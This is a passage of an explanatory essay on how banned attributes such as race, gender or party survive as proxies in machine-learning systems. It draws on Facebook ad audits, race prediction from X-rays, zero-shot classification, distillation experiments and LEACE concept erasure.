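Capacity is how accurately a feature can recreate the attribute. Almost any column has a little capacity for an attribute such as race. Use means the feature affects the model's prediction. The target is unused if the model does not use the attribute itself. Substitution means the model uses the feature because it cannot use the attribute. The insurance example meets all four conditions. The address partly predicts the group, the model has no group column, and the address moves the prediction by $700, up from $200 when the model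 had that column.

A feature can reveal a withheld attribute and affect a model's prediction without acting as a substitute for that attribute. In one of Tschantz's examples, a gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, and a model predicts which exit a customer will want for a pick-up. The locker room reveals the customer's sex, but its effect on the prediction presumably comes from its location in the building.

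The usual defence of a correlated feature is that the model uses it because it is predictive in its own right. This is sometimes true. The result of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not indirectly using race. One definition that Tschantz discusses calls a feature a proxy only if the attribute is more closely associated with the outcome than the feature is, so the test result is clearly not a proxy. This definition is too crude for the address the insurer uses, because it has to classify the whole feature one way or the other, and the defence holds for $200 of the address's effect but not for the other $500.

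An auditor can train the model with and without the attribute and compare the feature's weight in each case. The weight that remains when the attribute is available reflects the feature's own predictive value, and the rest comes from its use as a proxy. This comparison can't always identify which column is the proxy. If two columns are identical and both predict the outcome perfectly, ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights, gives each a weight of 0.5 when it has both, and a weight of 1 to either one alone. An auditor who tests the first column will conclude that it is a proxy for the second, and an auditor who tests the second will conclude the opposite. Tschantz argues that deciding between them requires outside knowledge.

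A feature's weight can also change when the model has rebuilt nothing. A model may have two unrelated ways to reach the required accuracy, an easier one through the banned attribute and a harder one through another feature. Without the attribute, it will rely on the other feature, even if that feature carries no information about the attribute. An auditor should therefore also check the feature's capacity to predict the attribute. Both checks require data on the banned attribute, so a company that never collects it can't run them.

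### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

A well-known test of withholding on a large commercial system came out of a lawsuit. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and brokers exclude protected groups from seeing housing ads. Facebook settled in March 2019 and agreed, among other things, to change Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people, the source audience, and finds other users who resemble them. For ads about housing, jobs and credit, Facebook introduced a modified version, Special Ad Audiences, which could not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or whom users said they were interested in. It could still use country, region, profession and field of study, and Facebook said that it relied on similarities in online behaviour.

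Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They drew source lists of 10,000 people with a known make-up from New York and North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's gender and age. They used each list to create one audience with the old tool and one with the new, each equal to 1% of Facebook's American users. They then showed both audiences the same plain advertisement for Google's search engine and used Facebook's statistics to see who saw it.

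With a source list of only women, the old tool's ad went to 96.1% women and the new tool's to 91.2% women. (Elsewhere, the paper puts the old tool's figure above 97%.) With a list of only men, the ads went to over 99% men with the old tool and over 95% with the new. Facebook's delivery system seems to have favoured men in these tests, since a list that was half men led to an audience of about 70% men with the old tool. The audience that the new tool built from the female list may therefore have been more than 91.2% women.

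The age results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests, which describes the new audiences as almost as biased as the old ones. The table shows how much of each ad's delivery went to the same age band as the source list.

| Age of everyone on the source list | Delivered to that age band, old tool | Delivered to that age band, new tool | Average age reached, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
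| 18–24 | 88.7% | 88.3% | 22.0, 22.0 |
| 25–34 | 66.9% | 62.9% | 27.0, 26.8 |
| 35–44 | 54.8% | 36.1% | 36.0, 33.8 |
| 45–54 | 49.7% | 32.6% | 46.1, 44.3 |
| 55–64 | 39.6% | 31.3% | 57.8, 55.1 |
| 65 and over | 66.4% | 48.5% | 63.5, 57.7 |

Withholding age made no difference for the youngest users. For people between 35 and 54, it cut the share in the right band by about a third, and the list meant for people aged 35 to 44 reached more people aged 25 to 34 (49.4%) than people of the right age. The tool could still tell the young from the old but was worse at telling neighbouring age bands apart. Because its errors were mostly near misses, the averages don't show this.

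Race was harder to measure, because Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad. Sapiezynski and colleagues used the North Carolina records, which do list race, and the estimate on Facebook's ad-buying page of how many people an ad could reach. They made audiences from 10,000 Black or 10,000 white voters, then recorded how much the estimate fell when they excluded a larger list of 900,000 Black or white voters. In one case it fell by 37,000, from 397,000 to 360,000. Facebook could reach 81,000 people on the larger list, so the audience contained about 46% of them.

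| Source list | Tool | Share of the large Black list in the audience | Share of the large white list in the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Old | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | New | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Old | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | New | 10.4% | 35.8% |

By the ratio of the two shares, the new tool was more skewed than the old one. The audience from the Black source list was 5.1 times as likely to include someone from the Black list as someone from the white list, up from 3.8 times. The increase may be chance, because when Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the procedure with 20 separate source lists for each race, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller. The method also covers only voters on the two large lists. Most people in the audiences were not on them, and nobody outside Facebook knows their race, so the researchers call the result suggestive.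 The same method showed a milder skew by political party with both tools.

In a further test, Sapiezynski and colleagues posed as an employer wanting to advertise to people like its own staff. They generated some 12 million possible email addresses for Facebook staff and gave the list to the new tool. Facebook matched 11,000 of the addresses to users. Men made up 88% of the people who saw the job ad, compared with 54% when the list was of random Americans. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15% for the random list.

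The defence that a feature counts for its own sake has some force in the case of Facebook's employees. They share a profession, which the settlement allowed the tool to use, and that would lead to a mostly male audience even if the tool had no other proxy for gender. The defence is much weaker for the voter lists. Sapiezynski and colleagues chose those people by gender alone, so the women on the list had little in common beyond being women registered to vote in New York. A tool that searches for users who resemble them gains a lot from using any behaviour that is more common among women. Facebook also had a great deal of data on behaviour, so the conditions for recovering gender from proxies were close to ideal.

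But the experiment measures only the result. The old tool may already have relied mostly on behaviour, in which case removing the gender field would have changed few of its weights. In Tschantz's terms, that would be proxy use without substitution. Sapiezynski and colleagues don't think Facebook built the tool wrongly or broke the settlement.

They also found a skew that the ban did not remove. They targeted two job ads at the same audience, which they expected to be balanced, but Facebook showed the ad for supermarket jobs to a group that was 72% women and the ad for jobs in artificial intelligence to a group that was 66% men. This happened because Facebook's delivery system predicts separately for each ad who is likely to be interested. Advertisers could also reach particular groups through the interest categories that were still available. A later legal settlement ended the new tool.

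### Race in medical images

Proxies were an obvious thing to look for in Facebook's data on behaviour, but not in medical images. Radiologists generally believed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and a *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that they do no better than chance. A hospital that trained a network on X-rays alone would have had good reason to think that it had withheld race.

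Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from several large collections of images. On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, depending on the hospital and the racial group. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on whole chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The study covered Asian, Black and white patients and left out groups with too few patients or inconsistent records.

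Gichoya and colleagues then looked for the proxy. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays reached 0.61 at most. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The network's AUC stayed at about 0.95 when they removed the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows up, and when they reduced the resolution to as low as 160 by 160 pixels. In most cases, a network that saw only a ninth of the image did nearly as well as one that saw all of it. The network could still predict race from some filtered images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. Disease may be part of the explanation, because the AUC was 0.75 after training on data in which disease was equally common in each group. The researchers could not isolate any feature that accounted for the rest, and concluded that removing race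 from medical images might be impossible.

Later work has found several partial explanations for how models recognise race in chest x-rays. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, found that a model given only the proportion of pixels at each shade of grey still predicted race with an AUC of 0.77. Part of the signal therefore lies in the overall exposure or contrast, which a model can detect without seeing the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, point to research that found a major contribution from technical settings, such as the patient's position relative to the machine.

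Proxies can also be patient characteristics that happen to differ between racial groups in the data. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted sex well (an AUC of 0.85 at a second hospital) and race much less well (0.63 to 0.71). The researchers then altered the training data so that white patients were mostly male and the others mostly female. The network predicted race better as they made this imbalance more extreme, reaching an AUC of about 0.85, by which point it was recognising sex. The patients' other illnesses alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.62. These results show how a network can predict race without any feature specific to race, though Duffy and colleagues don't claim that the same holds for X-rays, where the recorded characteristics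 explain much less. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, report that models can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

All these networks were trained to predict race. Training a network to find disease rewards recognising race less directly. When Sutariya and Petersen froze such a network and trained a new output layer to predict race from its representations, the AUC was only 0.64, on a test set with equal numbers of positive cases from each racial group. General-purpose encoders, which turn an image into a representation for many later tasks, retain more. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a linear probe predicted race from three of them with AUCs of 0.68, 0.76 and 0.78. The one that scored 0.76, DINOv2, was trained on ordinary pictures without labels, so nothing in its training specifically rewarded recognising race in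 X-rays, but an encoder that keeps most of the information in an image will keep the proxies too.

Researchers still disagree about whether diagnostic networks go on to use race. Gichoya and colleagues thought they appear to, because earlier studies had found that such networks miss disease more often in Black patients. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, also concluded that networks use demographic information as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen are more doubtful. They cite work in which networks trained to detect disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, and in which differences in missed diagnoses tended to disappear after researchers adjusted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

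A difference in error rates between groups is weak evidence that a classifier recognises those groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, compared 117 chest X-ray classifiers at two hospitals. At one hospital, 107 classifiers had false alarm rates that differed significantly between racial groups, by a median of 12 per 100 healthy images. None of the classifiers was significantly better at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one group than in another. The same pattern appeared when they built classifiers on an untrained encoder with random weights. Racial groups can therefore get different error rates from a system whose encoder never learned to recognise race.

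Attempts to remove the proxies from the images have had modest results. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to a box around the lungs, which lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 at an outside hospital and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but the AUC for diagnosis at that hospital also fell, from 0.742 to 0.696. Neither method made a clear difference on images from the hospital that supplied the training data.

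Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals check a classifier's alarm threshold separately for each racial group before retraining it. A hospital can do that only if it has recorded its patients' race. Gichoya and colleagues likewise recommend that medical image collections include self-reported race where possible, so that researchers can test for the effects of race even though the network is never given that label.

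## Rebuilding a banned category from those still allowed

The proxies in the X-ray experiments emerged during training, and researchers have struggled to name them. A banned category can also be rebuilt from permitted categories with ordinary names. A photo app with no gorilla label might still tag pictures "black fur" and "heavy build", and a user who searches for both will find gorillas. This requires no change to the network's weights, only a description of the banned category in permitted terms, which the user or sometimes another model can supply.

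### How permitted labels add up

Suppose that 1% of the pictures in an app show gorillas and that the app has three permitted tags. The numbers are invented.

| Tag | Share of gorilla pictures with the tag | Share of other pictures with the tag | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fur | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| Walking on knuckles | 60% | 6% | 10 |
| Heavy build | 90% | 18% | 5 |

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common the tag is among gorilla pictures as among the others. Each tag multiplies the odds that a picture shows a gorilla by its ratio:

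```
                            odds          probability
no tags                     1 : 99         1%
black fur                  20 : 99        17%
+ walking on knuckles     200 : 99        67%
+ heavy build           1,000 : 99        91%
```

None of the tags alone identifies a gorilla, but a picture with all three probably shows one. However, many gorilla pictures don't have all three tags. In a collection of 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show gorillas, a search for all three tags finds about 43 of the gorilla pictures and 4 others. A search without "walking on knuckles" finds 72 gorilla pictures, but also 71 others.

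Like the majority vote among weak proxies, the multiplication assumes independence. Chimpanzees break this assumption because they also have black fur and walk on their knuckles. Suppose half of the other pictures tagged "black fur" are also tagged "walking on knuckles". The second tag's ratio then falls from 10 to 1.2, and the final probability from 91% to 55%. The permitted tags therefore need to include one that separates the banned category from the category most similar to it.

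### Recognising classes without labelled examples

Computer-vision researchers made a method out of this, called attribute-based classification, to save the work of collecting pictures for every kind of object. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, described a system that detects objects from a description written by a person, with no training pictures of those objects. The general procedure has four steps:

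1. A person lists attributes, such as colours and body parts, and records which of them each class has.
2. The developer trains a classifier for each attribute, using pictures of classes that do have examples.
3. For a new picture, the attribute classifiers estimate which attributes are present.
4. The system compares these estimates with the description of each new class and picks the class that fits best.

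In *Attribute-based classification for zero-shot learning of object categories* (2013), Lampert and colleagues tested the method on Animals with Attributes, their collection of more than 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. The system is usually trained on 40 of the animals and tested on whether it can recognise the other ten, according to *Attributes2Classname* (2017).

Deleting the gorilla label and every gorilla picture from such a system would leave the attribute classifiers nearly intact, because they also learn "black" or "has hands" from other animals. A developer could restore the category by adding one line to the table of descriptions.

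Somebody has to write that line, which *Recovering the Missing Link* (2016) calls a major drawback. It is a small one for someone trying to get round a ban, because a person who wants to find gorillas usually knows what they look like. A bigger problem in the early systems was that attributes were often harder to learn than the objects themselves, which is why *Zero Shot Recognition with Unreliable Attributes* (2014) still described the approach as a proof of concept. The tests were also easier than real use, because the system typically chose only among the new classes and could not confuse them with the 40 it had trained on.

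### When a label is only a phrase

Image-text models made the separate attribute classifiers unnecessary. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for pictures and one for text, trained together so that a picture and a phrase describing it get similar representations. To classify a picture, a user writes a phrase for each category, typically "a photo of a" followed by the name, and the model picks the phrase whose representation is closest to the picture's. In effect, the text encoder produces a new row of the output layer for each phrase. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) explains that the standard test on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, uses reworded class names because they give higher accuracy than the official ones.

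Deleting a label from a system like this removes a phrase from a list, and anyone who can type their own phrases can put it back. If the product blocks the word "gorilla", the user can try describing the animal.

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, tested how far descriptions can replace a name. They asked GPT-3, a language model, which visible features distinguish each category, then scored a picture for each category by its average match to that category's features. In their main tests they kept the category name in every phrase, so their gain of 3 to 5 points of accuracy on ImageNet is little evidence about banned words.

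They also ran a smaller test that comes closer to a ban. They added pictures of two things that became famous only after CLIP's training, the ship Ever Given, which blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and the word game Wordle, to 50,000 ImageNet pictures. CLIP could not know what either name meant. The search by name found no Wordle pictures among its top ten results and one picture of the ship, which had its name painted on the side. The search by description found all the pictures of both. That is a striking result, but it covers only two categories, both with an unusual appearance, and a handful of pictures. (Menon and Vondrick give the number as five per category, though their account of the ship implies ten.)

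Descriptions do much worse at separating many similar categories. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (Gare, Shi and colleagues, 2026) removed the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and left only descriptions.

| What the model compares with the picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class name | 55.3% |
| Class name and a language model's description | 59.5% |
| The language model's description, no name | 15.5% |
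| Five attributes per class, chosen with labelled pictures, no name | 23.8% |
| A full list of weighted attributes, chosen with 16 labelled pictures per class, no name | 45.5% |

Guessing would score 0.1%, so descriptions do carry information, but they recover little more than a quarter of the accuracy that names give. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports a similar result on pictures of pets, with 88% accuracy using names and 15% using only descriptions. Descriptions do worse partly because language models describe the typical case. For example, they describe strawberries as red, which counts against every strawberry in a collection of black-and-white sketches.

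Choosing the attributes from labelled pictures closes most of the gap, but it requires pictures of the banned category. One picture per class gave 23.2% with the full list. Anyone with the pictures who can read the network's representations might as well train a new output row, as in the relearning experiments. The attribute list is more useful to people who can only type phrases into a search box.

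These experiments all removed every name at once, but a ban on "gorilla" leaves the other 999 names in place. Those names help a user discard pictures that are obviously chimpanzees or bears. But one of them, such as "chimpanzee", might match a photo of a gorilla better than any description of a gorilla does. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. Gare and colleagues also used one of the smaller versions of a 2021 model, so their figures probably understate what a current system can do with a good description.

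### Learning a missing digit from another model's scores

A description of a banned category can also consist entirely of numbers. In distillation, a developer trains one network, the student, to copy the output of another, the teacher. For each picture, the teacher scores every label, including the wrong labels. If it gives one handwritten 2 a relatively high score for "3" and another 2 a relatively high score for "7", the student learns something about what 3s and 7s look like.

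The wrong labels usually have tiny probabilities, which would hardly affect the student's training. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, therefore divided all the scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

```
q_k = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + ... + exp(z_K / T)]
```

For example, suppose the teacher's scores for a picture are 14 for "2", 4 for "3" and −2 for "7". At T = 1, the probability of "3" is about 0.00005 and that of "7" is about 0.0000001. At T = 20, the three probabilities are 0.49, 0.30 and 0.22, so the student can easily learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7.

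Hinton and colleagues trained a large teacher model on all ten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then trained a smaller student model on the teacher's probabilities, leaving out every picture of a 3. The student made 206 errors on the 10,000 test pictures. It got 133 of the 1,010 pictures of a 3 wrong, so it recognised 87% of them.

Most of those errors occurred because the student's constant for "3" was much too low, as happens in networks that never see a class as the correct answer. Raising it by 3.5 brought the student to 109 errors in total, 14 of them on 3s. It then recognised 98.6% of the 3s without having trained on any. Hinton and colleagues chose 3.5 because it worked best on the test pictures, so this figure slightly overstates the student's accuracy. A student trained on all ten digits made 74 errors.

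In a harsher version, the student trained only on 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of the test pictures, which covered all ten digits, but this fell to 13.2% when Hinton and colleagues lowered the constants for 7 and 8 by 7.6.

The teacher had trained on 3s, and it gave the student a score for "3" on every picture. Removing a category's pictures is therefore an incomplete ban if the developer then trains the new model on an older model's scores. Because the experiment removed the category's pictures but left its label in place, it isn't evidence that a network can work out a new category from unrelated ones.

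A more recent experiment suggests that removing the banned label from the teacher's scores can fail to stop a student from learning the category. Cloud and colleagues gave a digit classifier, the teacher, some extra outputs that stood for nothing, and trained it on digits in the usual way. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that the student started from the same initial weights and trained only to copy the extra outputs on random noise, so it never received a digit, a label or a digit score. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that, with three extra outputs, the student still classified more than 50% of the test digits correctly, where guessing would score 10%. The shared starting point matters because it lets changes from the teacher's digit training carry over to the student. The same paper reports that accuracy stayed close to 10% when only the constants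 in the student could change.

Another successor to the missing-digit test withheld individual items rather than a whole class. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had a teacher memorise random points with random labels, so there was no pattern for a student to discover. They trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. With three possible labels, students trained on the plain labels got about 30% right, no better than guessing, while students trained on the teacher's probabilities for each label got about 50%.

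In a second experiment, a small network, the teacher, memorised sums in modular arithmetic, where the answer is the remainder after division by 113. Given enough of the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 10, students answered every withheld sum correctly. They copied the teacher so closely that they also failed on the sums it had never learned. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities were nearly the same as plain labels, and the students' performance no longer depended on the teacher. Passing on only the teacher's top answer therefore leaks much less than passing on all its scores.

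### Facebook's sensitive advertising categories

Facebook's advertising system is probably the largest real example of people rebuilding banned categories from permitted ones. Facebook labels users with interests it infers from their activity on and off the site, and advertisers choose which of these labels to target.

In 2020 Facebook removed the labels that came closest to naming race, such as "African-American multicultural affinity". *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?*, by the news organisation The Markup, examined ads that Facebook showed to a paid national panel of users between March and July 2021. It reported that advertisers were instead using interests such as "African-American culture", "Gospel music" and "Historically black colleges and universities". For example, the retailer Family Dollar combined "Coupons" and "Discount stores" with "Black History month"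 and the names of several Black fraternities and sororities. None of the ads The Markup found appeared to break civil rights law.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, began a much larger removal on 19 January 2022, withdrawing interests that referred to health, race or ethnicity, political affiliation, religion or sexual orientation. *Updating Meta's Detailed Targeting options starting January 19, 2022* (Chen, 2021) gives "Chemotherapy", "LGBT culture" and "Catholic Church" as examples. Campaigns that already used these interests could generally continue until 17 March.

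The Markup had started collecting sensitive interests the previous October, along with the alternatives that Facebook's tools suggested for them. An advertiser who typed "African American culture", for instance, was shown "BET", a television channel aimed at Black viewers, and "Essence (magazine)". The reporters used Facebook's audience estimates to measure how many people were in the audiences for both interests in each pair, then checked at the end of January which interests were still available. The table shows some of the pairs from The Markup's *Facebook Promised to Remove “Sensitive” Ads. Here’s What It Left Behind*.

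| Removed | Still available | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BET | BET Hip Hop Awards | 99% of the audience |
| Fox News Channel | Judge Jeanine Piro (a Fox News presenter) | 86% of people tagged with Piro also had the Fox News tag |
| Gay pride | RuPaul's Drag Race | more than 13 million people |
| Diabetes mellitus awareness | Sugar substitute | not given |
| Hispanic culture | Spanish language | not given |

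In the BET case, advertisers could still buy almost exactly the same audience under another name after the ban. The other overlaps are harder to interpret. The 86% figure means that few people in the Piro audience fell outside the Fox News audience, but Fox News may have had many more followers whom "Judge Jeanine Piro" would miss. The 13 million could be most of the "Gay pride" audience or a small part of it. All the overlaps also compare one interest with another, and don't measure how many people interested in BET are Black. A 99% overlap therefore shows that the replacement identifies Black people about as well as the banned label did, but not how well either does so.

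Advertisers used the replacements. Medtronic advertised an insulin pen to people interested in "Sugar substitute", and Facebook promoted its own groups to people interested in "Vibe (magazine)", a replacement for removed terms that had reached Black users. After The Markup asked about the options, Facebook removed several, including "BET Hip Hop Awards" and "RuPaul's Drag Race", and said that removal was ongoing.

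The ban also inconvenienced people with good reasons to reach a particular group. SMASH Labs, a medical research group that recruits gay and bisexual men for studies, switched from targeting "LGBT culture" to targeting pop-culture terms such as "RuPaul's Drag Race". Daniel Carr, a recruitment consultant for the group, said that recruitment held steady and that the change had achieved nothing except letting Facebook claim it didn't allow such targeting.

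### Measuring how well an interest stands in for a party

The Markup's examples were the most conspicuous ones, so they don't show how common strong proxies were. Sapiezynski, who had led the test of Special Ad Audiences, and several colleagues measured this for the 2022 American midterm elections in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024). The study covers 22,479 accounts and tests whether the interests that political advertisers could still choose divided people by party. It uses a simple measure of skew:

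```
skew = (R − D) / (R + D)

R = share of Republicans who have the interest
D = share of Democrats who have the interest
```

A skew of 1 means that only Republicans have the interest, −1 means that only Democrats do, and 0 means that it is equally common in both parties. Ted Nugent, a rock musician known for his conservative politics, was an interest of 12.3% of Republicans and 5.2% of Democrats, which gives a skew of 0.40 (0.41 if calculated from these rounded shares).

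If an advertiser starts with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats and keeps only those interested in Nugent, about 70% of the remaining audience will be Republican. The likelihood ratio is 12.3 / 5.2, or about 2.4, which is far lower than the ratio for the invented gorilla tags. This filter also excludes nearly 88% of Republicans.

Adding a second interest improves either the reach or the accuracy. If another interest had the same shares as Nugent and were independent of it within each party, an ad for people with at least one of the two would reach 23% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats. This would nearly double the reach and leave the skew at 0.39. An ad for people with both interests would have a skew of 0.70, so its audience would be about 85% Republican, but it would reach only 1.5% of Republicans.

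Excluding people works less well. An advertiser who tries to avoid Republicans by excluding Nugent's fans still reaches 88% of Republicans and 95% of Democrats, so the audience is only about 52% Democratic.

Nugent was one of the stronger cases. No interest in the study was a perfect proxy for party, and most were barely skewed. Removing the explicit political categories therefore did reduce what an advertiser could do with a single menu choice. But a campaign can still use an imperfect proxy, since an ad that reaches 70% supporters wastes less money than one that reaches 50%. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* found that major political advertisers did target such interests.

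Advertisers could also bypass the menu with Facebook's Custom Audiences tool, which lets them upload names, addresses or phone numbers and show ads to the matching users. A campaign with a list of registered Republicans doesn't need to use interest in Ted Nugent as a proxy. The removal probably mattered most to advertisers who had no such list.

People who control an ad's audience list can deliberately build a nearly exact proxy. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes how auditors do this to measure race, which Meta doesn't report. They upload only Black voters from some regions of North Carolina and only white voters from the others, then infer each viewer's race from their region.

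### Changes and audits in 2025 and 2026

Meta has since made the menu of interests smaller and less precise, mainly for commercial reasons. Swipe Insight's *Meta Removes Detailed Targeting Exclusions from Ad Platform* (2025) reports that in January 2025 Meta announced that advertisers could no longer exclude people by interest, although they could still exclude uploaded lists. Meta argued that campaigns performed better without such exclusions. According to MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options*, it reported a 22.6% improvement in the median cost per conversion (the cost of getting one person to buy or sign up).

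In October 2025 Meta began merging interests into broader groups. In the release notes for its advertising software, *Version 24.0* (2025), Meta warned that older campaigns with the affected interests would stop running by 15 January 2026 unless advertisers updated them.

Merging can weaken a proxy more than deleting a few sensitive names does. Suppose Meta combined "Ted Nugent" with another musician whom 20% of each party likes, and the two groups of fans don't overlap. The merged interest would cover 32.3% of Republicans and 25.2% of Democrats, and its skew would fall from 0.40 to 0.12. But the effect depends on which interests Meta combines. A group made up entirely of conservative celebrities would keep its skew and reach more people.

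The advertiser's choice of interests also matters less than it did. For most campaign goals, Meta's system now treats the chosen interests only as suggestions, according to *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion*, a blog post by the advertising consultant Jon Loomer. Meta's predictions about who will respond then determine more of the audience. The earlier job-ad tests showed that those predictions can skew the audience even when the advertiser does nothing to skew it.

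Advertisers can still target particular groups in several ways. *Reckless Designs and Broken Promises* (2026) lists household income, American postal code, interests and behaviour among the targeting options that Meta still offered. According to Hutchinson's *Meta adds dedicated ad exclusion audiences* (2026), Meta also added dedicated exclusion audiences in August 2026, and presented them as a way to avoid people who don't want a brand's ads or whom the brand cannot legally target. Whether these options can stand in for a banned category depends on how the advertiser builds the audience.

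Outsiders have trouble checking this at Meta. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) used data that listed the age and gender each political advertiser had targeted, but not the interests or behaviour.

X, formerly Twitter, discloses more, and an audit of its ads found advertisers using words that stand for sensitive categories. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined ads that a limited number of major advertisers ran between September 2023 and May 2025. *When Personal Becomes Profitable* (2025) reports that the energy company TotalEnergies excluded users interested in Green politicians and environmental activists, and that Dell targeted keywords related to medications, faith and sexual orientation. The researchers judged by hand which keywords were sensitive, and keywords show whom an advertiser was aiming at, not who saw the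 ad. Civil-society groups relied on the audit in a complaint to European regulators the following month (CDT, *Joint Statement against Xs Sensitive Ads Targeting*, 2025).

The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data such as health or political opinions. Official auditors must check this, and *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) finds their methods weak at detecting proxies. YouTube's auditors, for example, relied on an allow list, a fixed menu that contains no sensitive options. Such a list can rule out "depression" as a targeting option, but it doesn't show whether a combination of harmless options picks out the same people.

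An advertiser may not need any information about the viewers. Zard, Goga and colleagues, in *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board’s Guidelines 3/2025*, point out that a seller of health supplements can place ads on YouTube videos titled "Coping with depression", and a political campaign can choose channels aimed at Christian, Muslim or Jewish audiences. The choice of video takes the place of the banned category, and they argue that the practice may fall outside the European ban because the advertiser processes no personal data.

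## Erasing the category from the representation

After a developer deletes a label, a column or a menu option, the information that identifies the category usually remains elsewhere. Erasure changes the representation so that a specified type of predictor can no longer recover the category from it. This is useful to organisations that share representations instead of the original data. For example, a hospital might send a partner representations of its chest X-rays for lung disease research, but want to prevent the partner from learning anything else about the patients.

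### Removing a direction

In the toy network, a gorilla photo at (3, 2, 0) and a chimpanzee photo at (3, −1, 0) differ only in the second number. If the developer sets that number to zero for every photo, both land on (3, 0, 0), and no new row of weights can separate them. In a real network the difference is usually spread over many numbers. The developer therefore finds the direction v, an arrow of length 1 that points from the average non-member to the average member, and subtracts each representation's component along it:

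```
h' = h − (h · v) v
```

This operation is a projection that gives members and non-members the same average representation. As a result, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, as measured by a convex loss (the usual kind for training classifiers). A probe's average score over a group equals its score on the group's average representation, so its average score is now the same for both groups. With a convex loss, replacing each score with this shared average never makes the average loss worse, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

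Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, also proved the converse, that if no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss, the averages must be equal. They showed that equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance, meaning no number in the representation tends to be higher or lower for members of the category. Researchers call a representation that meets this condition linearly guarded.

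Many edits satisfy the condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the average squared distance they move:

```
r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)
```

Here μ is the average representation. W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that covaries with the category, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original representation.

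The rescaling matters when the numbers in a representation are correlated. Suppose a representation has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Gorillas score higher than other animals on the first number but the same on the second. The plain projection sets the first number to 0, an average squared change of 1. LEACE replaces it with 0.8 times the second number, an average squared change of 0.36. The new first number carries no linear information about gorillas, because the second number carries none, but it keeps the part of the original that the second number could predict.

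Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled with the subject's gender and profession. They erased gender from the representations that BERT, a 2018 language model, computed for the biographies. Logistic regression, a standard linear probe, could then predict gender no better than by guessing, and the accuracy of an existing profession classifier fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often that classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers trained a new profession classifier on the altered representations, the gap was 0.158.

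Erasing a category harms a model's performance much more if the model relies on that category. Applying LEACE at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69.

### Where the guarantee stops

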